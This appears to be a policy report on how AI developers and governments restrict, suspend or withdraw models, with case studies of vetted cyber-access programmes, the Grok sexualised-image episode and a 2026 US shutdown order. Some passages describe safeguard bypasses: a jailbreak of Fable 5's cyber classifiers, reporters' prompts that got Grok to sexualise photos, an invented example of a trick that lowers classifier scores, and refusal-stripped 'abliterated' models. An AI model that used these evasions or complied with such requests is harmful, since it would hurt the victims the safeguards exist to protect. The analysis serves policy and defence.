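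Anthropic also changed its policy quickly. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities. A week later, it launched Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch, so these may have been nearly ready on 2 June. But the episode shows that defenders can't count on much notice before a public release.

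Restricting access at first gives trusted users a head start, which is more urgent when rival developers are catching up. If attackers will have a similar tool by December, a bank would rather start looking for flaws in its systems in April. Several providers restrict access at first, which lengthens the delay for attackers who depend on hosted models. This advantage is smaller if open-weight models follow within months, because people can use them without applying for access.

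### Getting in without permission

Restricting a model to trusted users fails if other people gain access. Security Boulevard (2026) carried a report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, the model restricted to the fewest users.

Every new member adds a way in. Suppose that each organisation in a programme has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is then

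1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39% with 50 members

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87% with 200 members

1 − 0.99^650 ≈ 99.9% with 650 members

The 1% is invented, but a large programme should expect breaches at any similar rate. These needn't be disastrous if the provider notices quickly, because it can then cut off the intruder. A breach that lasts an afternoon is much less serious than one that lasts all year, so these programmes depend on good monitoring. This is a sensible reason for Google to require member organisations to track their employees' use, and for OpenAI to be wary of customers whose requests it can't store.

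Hardware-backed passkeys counter the common trick of getting a member to reveal a password, because a thief still can't log in without the member's device. They protect less against malware on a computer where the member has already logged in, and not at all against a member who sells access or turns out to be a criminal. Identity checks can deter such members, because the provider can give their names to the police. The checks are less likely to deter people with false papers, and may not deter hackers who work for a hostile government and don't expect it to arrest them.

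### Who is left out

In its June post, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities. Glasswing had invited about 200. The selection makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few invitations, but it favours organisations that are already large. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller competitors don't have access to the same tool.

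When Google restricted an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July, it published no selection criteria, as noted in TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Fairwind now has published conditions, but its checks are designed for organisations. Researchers who work alone find many important flaws, but they have no security team to nominate.

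A government can also decide whether defenders in other countries get access. A hospital in Lyon may run the same software as one in Chicago, but the American partners regained access to Mythos 5 first. Providers do give foreign defenders access when they can. Google is offering Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to a cyber version of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*.

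Defenders of restricted programmes point out that outsiders benefit too. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, everyone who updates Firefox is safer. Techzine reports that Anthropic now lets Glasswing partners share their findings with regulators and open-source maintainers. This argument is good for widely used software but poor for a small company's own website or payroll system, which none of the 200 organisations has any reason to examine.

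Choosing who may use the best defensive tools also gives a few companies considerable power. They can favour large customers or keep out a critic or competitor, and a rejected applicant may never learn why. OpenAI argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants automated checks against objective criteria instead. Clear criteria would reduce favouritism, but OpenAI would still write them and run the checks. Published rules, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company would help more, and would cost little compared with the vetting.

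OpenAI's approach excludes fewer honest people, while Anthropic's gives each applicant more scrutiny. The better choice depends on how dangerous the ability is. For help with reading malware or testing one's own network, an identity check with monitoring seems enough. For a model that can break into well-defended systems with little human help, a shorter list of approved users is easier to justify, provided it grows as the safeguards improve.

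### Why vetting suits hacking better than persuasion

Relatively few people need to find and exploit software flaws, and many of them can prove that need through an employer or a contract. Providers can also separate much of this work from a model's other uses, so withholding the most dangerous parts takes little away from ordinary customers.

Nearly everyone needs persuasive writing, whether for a job application, a complaint to the council or a campaign leaflet. A provider that limited it to approved users would have to approve most of its customers or leave them with a much less useful product. There's also no equivalent of the system owner's permission, because nobody has to authorise an attempt to change a voter's mind. A company that issued permits for this would be licensing political speech.

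Vetting might not catch the people who would misuse a model. The French advertising company with the 70 fake news sites and the Turkish company behind the Malaysian election platform were both real businesses that could probably have passed an identity check. Staff of Russian state media could have proved that they were journalists. Withholding the newest model from propagandists also achieves less than withholding it from hackers, because propagandists mostly struggle to find readers and an older model writes well enough for them.

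Narrower limits could still work. A provider could reserve models specially trained to persuade, like those of Hackenburg and colleagues, for approved researchers without affecting anyone's job application. It could also require proof of identity from customers who want to generate thousands of political posts a day. The French company could still get an account, but the provider would have a name for the account holder.

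## What happened when hosted models were taken offline?

Taking a model away from people who already use it is less targeted than vetting them before they get access. Until 2026, companies and governments had tried it only briefly or in part.

In November 2022, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers to help researchers write. Users soon showed that it produced fluent nonsense with invented references, and scientists complained that it would flood their fields with fakes. Meta removed the demonstration after three days but left the weights available, so anyone determined enough could still run the model. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references, and kept it online.

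Midjourney, a company whose model generates images, suspended its free trials in March 2023. Its founder, David Holz, blamed people who opened throwaway accounts to get free images. Many people assumed the suspension was connected to fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat, which had just spread around the world. The trials had never included the newest version of the model, which had made those pictures, and paying customers could still make similar ones.

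Later withdrawals went further, and governments ordered most of them.

| Case | Who decided | What stopped | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galactica, 2022 | Meta | The public demonstration | Permanently |
| Midjourney, 2023 | Midjourney | Free trials | No end date announced |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | The service in Italy | About four weeks |
| Grok on X, 2026 | X | Image tools for non-paying users, then some edits for everyone | No end date announced |
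| Grok, 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | The chatbot in each country | About ten days to three weeks |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | US government for foreign nationals, Anthropic for everyone else | The model worldwide | Two weeks for selected US organisations, longer for others |
| Fable 5, 2026 | The same | The model worldwide | Nearly 19 days |

### Italy without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to the way OpenAI had collected personal data to train ChatGPT. The chatbot became unavailable in Italy around 1 April and returned in late April, after OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns. The dispute was about privacy rather than misuse, but the case is useful here because two economists measured how the block affected people's work, which hardly anyone has done for the other cases.

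David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub keeps a public, timed log of what each programmer does. They compared the change in Italy with the change in countries that had no block:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes whatever affected all the countries at once, such as the approach of Easter.

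Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed 8,193 users, 1,786 of them in Italy and the rest in Austria and France, and reported their results within three weeks of the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day was normally about 2.4%. It fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in the first two working days of the block, and then recovered.

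That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers estimated the block's effect on four measures of activity, in two groups of users and two periods, and only one of the 16 estimates, the drop in releases, was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, 16 tests would produce nearly one significant result on average by chance.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces the economists' early paper and reaches a different conclusion. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and uses the four working days before Good Friday. It finds no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output. For the first two working days, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to do some productive work, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed,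 but this advantage then shrank. Experienced users dealt with slightly fewer routine problems.

One possible explanation is that in 2023 ChatGPT often wrote faulty code and beginners couldn't spot the faults. Another is that it distracted them. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology that the block did not cover. Going by the best evidence, four weeks without ChatGPT did very little harm to Italian programmers' work. That finding may well not hold today, when programmers hand whole tasks to a model.

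The 2023 paper also examined how people got round the block. It compared Italy with an estimate, based on other EU countries, of what would have happened without the block. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and by about 21 points on average over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also rose, but only through its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise. These had about 9% more Italian users than expected.

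The searches show that people wanted to evade the block but don't establish that they succeeded. However, the search peak lasted only a day or so, which is consistent with people finding a way around the block. The block would have made no difference to a criminal who already used a VPN.

### Grok's sexualised images

The misuse of Grok in early 2026 was on a far larger scale, yet xAI never shut the model down. Grok has its own account on the social network X. From late December 2025, large numbers of users sent it photographs of real women and children, and Grok removed or changed the clothes and posted the results publicly, so a single request both created and published an image.

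Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Their newspaper, The New York Times, had two AI models sort 525,000 of the images, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

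The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, put the total at just over three million, or 65%, based on a random sample of 20,000 images. It included men and children and counted people in swimwear, so its broader definition probably explains much of the gap. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group extrapolated to more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower, but even the lower figure would be above 18,000.

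X imposed limits in stages. By 9 January it had restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, though Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the Grok app still made pictures for anyone. On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis on X, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover the app or the website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

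Several groups checked whether the images had stopped. The research organisation AI Forensics sampled what Grok posted on X before and after the first limits (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Reuters had nine reporters give Grok test requests after X announced its curbs (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined the 50,041 that contained a Grok-generated image they could still retrieve (*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, 2026).

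| Source | Period | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing | About half |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | The same | Below 10% |
| Reuters | After the new curbs | Test requests that produced a sexualised image | 45 of 55 |
| Reuters | Five days later | The same | 29 of 43 |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Share of image conversations on X in which Grok sexualised a real person on request | About 3% |

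AI Forensics recorded a large fall, and the absolute number of images must have fallen further, because far fewer people could use the tool. Most of the recorded fall came before X announced the measures of 14 January. The paywall probably caused much of it, perhaps along with safeguards that X had added without saying so, and some users may have lost interest.

The Reuters test measured how often Grok complied with such requests, not how often people made them. According to Malwarebytes, in 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had said that the person in the photograph was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. With so few requests, the lower rate in the second round could be due to chance. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused identical requests, so effective safeguards against this kind of misuse existed, and xAI could have used them.

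The 3% figure can't be compared with the earlier ones to show a further decline. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied, which is a much stricter criterion than minimal clothing. A model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. The study began after X's limits took effect, so it has no baseline from before them. X had declined the researchers' request for data under EU law, so they collected public posts through their own accounts.

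The most useful finding for anyone who has to respond is that nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. Banning those nine would have been a smaller step than any of the limits X announced, and it would have removed some 300 images of this kind from the sample. X had restricted these tools to subscribers, whose accounts are harder to replace than free ones because they require payment.

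The limits seem to have achieved much less outside X. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content in a mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics also found that Grok's app and website produced far more explicit images than its account on X did. Moving the misuse out of public view still helps victims somewhat, because strangers no longer see each image as soon as Grok makes it, although the person who made it can still post it later.

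Three governments blocked Grok rather than wait for better safeguards. Indonesia did so around 10 January, Malaysia followed within a day, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to the Lowy Institute. All three presented the blocks as temporary and conditional. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by 26 January, after X agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia kept its block until 1 February. In RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026), an Indonesian official said that X had given a written commitment and that access was returning "conditionally".

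A national block is a poor way to protect people from this harm, because users in other countries can still alter photographs of people who live there. The block works as pressure on the company, much as it did in Italy, where the service also came back after the company made promises. It is hard to say how much pressure these three blocks added, because X had introduced its first limits before Indonesia acted and was facing investigations in several other countries, soon followed by an EU one. Nobody seems to have studied whether Indonesians or Malaysians evaded the blocks, as Italians tried to.

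### The order of 12 June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was more complete than any of these. A single report of one bypass triggered it, and it affected every user worldwide within hours. In *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Stan (2026) describes it as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse and told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to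 Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies', but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's models.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links with China. Anthropic cut that company off when asked, but the episode damaged trust. Herrera and Nolan, citing The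 Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or remove the models. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without government approval. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, because US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner as exporting it.

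Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use them. The passport checks in programmes for vetted users would have revealed nationality, but Anthropic had no such check for the public and could hardly have inspected millions of passports in one evening.

The riskier model came back first. Talks in Washington stalled in the first week, but on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. This order makes sense if the decision depended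 on who the users were, because a short list of American organisations is easier to approve than the general public, whatever the model can do.

### A grave flaw or a trivial one

David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, set out the administration's case on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or take the model down. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government "reluctantly" issued the order. He found it inconsistent for a company that had called for Mythos to be regulated like a cyberweapon to dismiss a bypass that let people operate it. He denied that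 the earlier disputes had anything to do with the order.

Anthropic described a much narrower technique, which amounted to having the model read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without any bypass, and that defenders do this kind of work every day. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

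The two sides also disagree about what happened that Friday. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter summarising Politico's reporting, describes three calls between Amodei and senior officials. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and did not point to a broader one. The officials were unconvinced and cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily, but he asked for more time and information and would not commit to taking it down. The White House says the order was a last resort after hours of asking. Anthropic says it got a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat, and that nobody had asked it for anything.

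These accounts of the calls conflict less than they seem to. Nobody can train and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix the flaw or withdraw the model in that time was in practice a demand to withdraw it, which Amodei rejected. Whether that counts as refusing to fix the flaw depends on how much time one thinks he should have had.

Most of the published evidence about the flaw supports Anthropic. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

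One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, has publicly reviewed Amazon's report, at Anthropic's request. She runs the security company Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed any risk from it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with what the report contained.

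Anthropic chose the reviewer and ran the comparison, which is a reason for some caution. The comparison shows that the results in Amazon's report would hardly help an attacker, but it doesn't show how much more the same technique might have obtained. If Fable 5 could be led to search easy code for flaws, it might also have searched difficult code and found flaws that Haiku 4.5 never would. Trying the technique on hard targets that only a model like Mythos can break into would test this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not described such a test. The NSA's review might contain one, but the government has not published the review.

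So an official could reasonably have worried on Friday afternoon, but it is harder to explain why officials worried only about Anthropic. GPT-5.5, which was about as good as Mythos at cyberattacks, had also proved vulnerable to jailbreaks, as had every other system that UK AISI tested. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every new release in the industry, and this seems right. The press reported at the time that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build.

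The order may also have had a motive largely unrelated to the bypass of Fable 5. The news site Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) concludes that there was no jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, a position neither side holds. In his view, the government needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason, and deserves some deference if it says there is an emergency. His view has some merit, because Fable 5 was three days old, so few businesses depended on it, and pausing it for a weekend would have done little harm compared with what followed. But a company that gives way to an unexplained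 demand once will probably get more of them. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through an open legal process based on technical facts.

### The safety margin and the new classifier

Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic had set its classifiers. It has them block many requests that are probably harmless, as well as dangerous ones, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

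In an invented example, a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and anything that truly helps an attacker scores at least 70. Someone then finds a trick that lowers every request's score by 20 points.

| Request | True score | Score with the trick | If the provider blocks from 70 | If the provider blocks from 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine search for flaws in one's own code | 50 | 30 | Allowed with or without the trick | Allowed only with the trick |
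| Building a working attack | 75 | 55 | Allowed with the trick | Blocked either way |

With the limit at 40, the trick is a real bypass, because the user gets something the provider meant to block. But it only works for requests within the margin. To get help with the attack, the user would need a trick worth more than 35 points. The drawback of this limit is that it blocks honest people every day when their requests score between 40 and 70.

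Anthropic says Amazon's technique falls within the margin, which would make the bypass evidence that the margin worked as intended. But an official who had heard that Fable 5 was safe because it blocked such requests would see a safeguard that failed within days. A wide margin produces many more of these harmless failures because there is more for people to get past, so a provider that uses one should explain this to governments before launch.

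The fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, someone who tries the technique today still gets an answer from a model capable of the task, unless that model's own safeguards block the request. The new classifier would matter mainly if the technique could also have unlocked the harder work that only Fable 5's underlying model can do. The published evidence doesn't settle whether it could.

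Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It has promised to refine the classifier but has not published a false positive rate from before or after the change. A programmer whose work keeps going to the weaker model has in effect lost part of Fable 5, at least until Anthropic improves the classifier.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers judged both "extraordinarily strong". That finding is reassuring about the new version, but it casts doubt on the order's premise that the old one had failed. However, the quote comes from Anthropic's announcement, made when both sides wanted the matter closed.

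### What the suspension cost and prevented

No study like the Italian one exists for June 2026, so the effects have to be inferred. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The same government order would have done far more damage a year after launch, if hospitals and banks had been running on the model.

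The longer-lasting harm is probably uncertainty. Bove points out that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models at will could complicate the company's plans to sell shares. Foreign customers have more reason to worry. A company in Seoul or Lyon now knows that an American model can go offline on a Friday evening because of its users' nationality, and that American users may get it back first.

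Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and the partners outside the United States waited longer to get it back. Defenders had received it only on 9 June and could presumably fall back on Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Maintainers of open-source software were also still far behind in patching flaws already reported to them, so two weeks without a better tool for finding flaws may have delayed few repairs.

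There is no sign that the suspension hindered attackers. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used Fable or Mythos before or after it; cheaper models were enough. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to infect a machine with ransomware in a demonstration that same week. Criminals could still use that model, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 throughout the suspension.

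The order may still have prevented some attacks. Three days is very little time for criminals to adopt a new model, and attacks that never happened don't appear in reports. If the NSA had found that the bypass was more serious than Anthropic believes, closing it was very valuable. But the government has published no assessment of what the suspension achieved. When it ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but he did not say what had been wrong.

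The order changed how Anthropic deals with the government. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its own staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Negotiation could have produced most of this, and Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years. Still, the promises are more specific than before, and Anthropic probably would not have made them all in June without the shutdown.

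Less helpfully, the withdrawal may discourage companies from reporting flaws in a partner's model and give them a reason to tell the White House about flaws in a competitor's. Amazon's researchers rightly told the provider what they had found. Their chief executive then mentioned it to the White House, and within about a day and a half Amazon's own customers had lost access to the model. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched". Anthropic has since opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

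## Can a model be withdrawn once its weights are public?

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in one evening because it controlled access to every copy. A developer that has published its model's weights can only delete its own download page. Existing copies keep working, even offline, and send no usage data to anyone.

Bengio and colleagues see no way to withdraw every copy of a public model. They think removing it from the large platforms is still a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions, but not to determined ones. Some developers bypass the platforms. The French company Mistral released its first model as a torrent, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*. Users' computers pass pieces of a torrented file to one another, so no single host can delete it.

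### Three attempts to take a model back

In April 2024, a Microsoft team announced three language models in WizardLM's *Introducing WizardLM-2!*, which linked to the weights of two and promised the third within days. Microsoft deleted the weights a few hours later because the team had overlooked a required test for toxic output, such as abusive or hateful text. By then, several people had downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to GitHub and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

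Both models carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which allowed this. It is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the work, and the work's owner can't take that permission back from people who keep to the terms. A hosting company, OctoAI, offered one of the models under another name. Microsoft could still hold back the third model, which it hadn't yet published.

The page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from the company Runway, disappeared after the model had been public for almost two years. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the model's training data included images of child sexual abuse. They wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering it, so that it would vanish "from all but the darkest corners of the internet", as Fortune (2023) put it.

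Stable Diffusion v1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that users had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the preceding month. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, and Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page attributes the removal to Runway. That page is an archive of the model on Hugging Face and includes a file identical to the original.

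Another group's copy was also on Hugging Face, whose *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025. Hugging Face still listed 2.36 million that November. These counts normally cover the previous month and can include repeated downloads by the same person or program. The decline may be due more to better models becoming available than to Runway's decision. Either way, the model was still on a mainstream platform.

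The third case involved many small files. Civitai hosts image models, including adapters, which adjust a larger model to produce a particular style or face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them imitated real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted nearly 1.5 million Civitai downloads of such models for two popular families of image generator.

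In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. It gave uploaders short notice, then deleted at least 50,000 of the models. Users had already begun to organise an archive, and they wrote software to move the files in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under names like "Test model". A separate website listed the person each file imitated.

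According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), some of these files stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. But the 5,000 files are only about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, and people needed the separate website to find them. The ban probably made these models harder for casual users to get, though it could not remove the copies already on people's computers.

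*Monet*, a later study (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), found the same pattern on a larger scale. Across eight platforms, it identified 23,947 image models advertised for uses that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts. Most were for sexual images, and 935 imitated real people. About 41% were copies mirrored from other platforms. One site, CivArchive, indexes models from elsewhere and publishes no content policy. Of the 8,318 such models it listed, 997 were no longer on Civitai but still available through the archive.

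### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face also has to decide what to do about language models that someone has modified to remove their trained refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate this modification. Many were still there in November.

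Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break these rules, because it may have been made for another purpose. In early October, the platform took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another GLM-5.3 without safeguards, from the same uploader, was still on the site, and its name didn't mention hacking. Users had to accept conditions to download it. In the uploader's own tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

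If the rule depends on a model's advertised purpose, an uploader can comply by choosing a blander name. But Hugging Face hasn't applied even that rule consistently. Stokel-Walker found another version of GLM-5.3 that was advertised as built for offensive cybersecurity, and whose creators said they had tested it on producing ransomware. The company did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

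404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the platform had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but kept equivalent ones of Joe Biden. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that when an outsider reports a model, the report opens a public discussion. The uploader and anyone else who reads it can then save the files before staff decide.

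There is a reasonable argument for leaving many of these models up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". Security testers and novelists also get tired of refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 applications built with such models and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The others could serve good or bad ends. An AI model classified the applications without human checks, so the share is approximate, but banning every model with its refusals removed would clearly affect many ordinary projects.

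Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he objects to handing the finished product to everybody else. His objection seems the best reason for a platform to act, and it applies most strongly to models advertised for attacks, which few honest users would miss.

### Where a takedown does most

Deleting an uncensored model from Hugging Face achieves little once others have copied it. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people published 3,471 original uncensored models on the site. Others compressed these to run on ordinary computers, and 10a Labs found 8,164 such copies, an average of about 2.4 per original.

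Copying is much more concentrated than production. More than a thousand accounts made the originals, but three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. Acting against those three would remove more files than pursuing hundreds of producers. One of the three, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that its models persist elsewhere but doesn't count how many. Hosting of the image models is also concentrated. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files behind CivArchive to 424 Hugging Face accounts.

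Platforms can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file. The Civitai archivists used hashes to help visitors find deleted models, and 404 Media's reporter used a list from University of Zurich researchers to do the same. Hugging Face could check uploads against such a list. This would miss altered files, because even a small change produces a different hash. Comfy-Org, for example, offers a converted version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alongside the identical copy.

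Action by a single platform also has a limited effect. The applications that 10a Labs studied mentioned Ollama, another source of downloadable models, three times as often as direct downloads from Hugging Face. The study left out Chinese platforms such as ModelScope, where a request from an American company or court may have little effect.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* suggests that platforms could review some models before publishing them. A reviewer might have noticed WizardLM-2's missing test. But developers often upload many unfinished versions, and a platform that approves each one starts to look like a publisher, which could increase its legal responsibility.

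### Licences and traces

A developer can forbid harmful uses in its licence, but a fraud ring will ignore it, and usually only the rights owner or its agent can enforce it. Partnership on AI adds that restrictive terms may drive users towards models without any. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that restrictions also tend to get lost when someone modifies a model and uploads the result. Licences probably work best against established companies, which are easy to find and have something to lose. If WizardLM-2's terms had let Microsoft withdraw permission to use it, OctoAI would have had a reason to stop offering it.

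To enforce anything, the developer must first recognise its own model under another name. Some methods compare a suspicious model with known ones to infer which it descends from. Others plant a fingerprint before release, for instance by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret question, which the developer can later put to a service it suspects. A watermark in the weights serves the same purpose. All of these methods can fail if someone modifies the model enough, and the secret question is useless if the model runs on a private machine that the developer can't reach.

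A watermark stays in the text or picture a model produces, so it could in principle show that a letter sent to a bank customer came from a particular model. But whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off a watermark added by separate software, and can use further training to weaken one built into the weights. Even if the watermark survives, it identifies only the model and not the person who used it.

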